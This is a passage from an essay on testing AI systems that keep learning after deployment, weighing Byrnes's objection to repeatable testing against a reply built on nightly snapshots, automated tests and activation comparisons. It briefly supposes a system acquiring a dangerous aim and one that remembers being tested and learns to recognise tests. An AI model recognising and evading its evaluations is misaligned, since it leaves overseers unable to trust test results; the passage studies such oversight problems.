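All these checks compare a running model with a fixed file. Byrnes expects the most capable AI systems to keep learning while they work, as people do, and objects that the case for repeatable testing then no longer holds. Developers can still restore an earlier version and test it repeatedly, but the results apply to that version. The system may later learn things that none of its examiners anticipated.

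Small risks can add up quickly in such a system. If each day's learning has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous aim, the chance of this happening within a year is about 31 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵).

Belrose's argument about gradient descent suggests a reply. If the system learns on the job by gradient descent, its developers still choose what the learning rewards, and they can easily keep training it against bad behaviour. They can also save a copy every night, run the same tests on it, compare its activations with the previous day's and go back to an earlier version if something looks wrong. A system that learns gradually should be easier to follow than one its developer replaces every few months.

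This reply is strongest when there is one central system. If a million customers each have a copy that learns from its own work, there will soon be a million different models to inspect, and the nightly tests would have to use little compute and be fully automatic. The tests catch only what they are designed to catch. A system that remembers being tested may also learn to recognise the tests, which developers could prevent by testing copies and keeping what those copies learn out of the working system.

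People keep changing too, and agencies re-examine them far less often. Ames's two polygraph tests were five years apart. A developer who rechecked an AI every night would at least have a record of when it changed.
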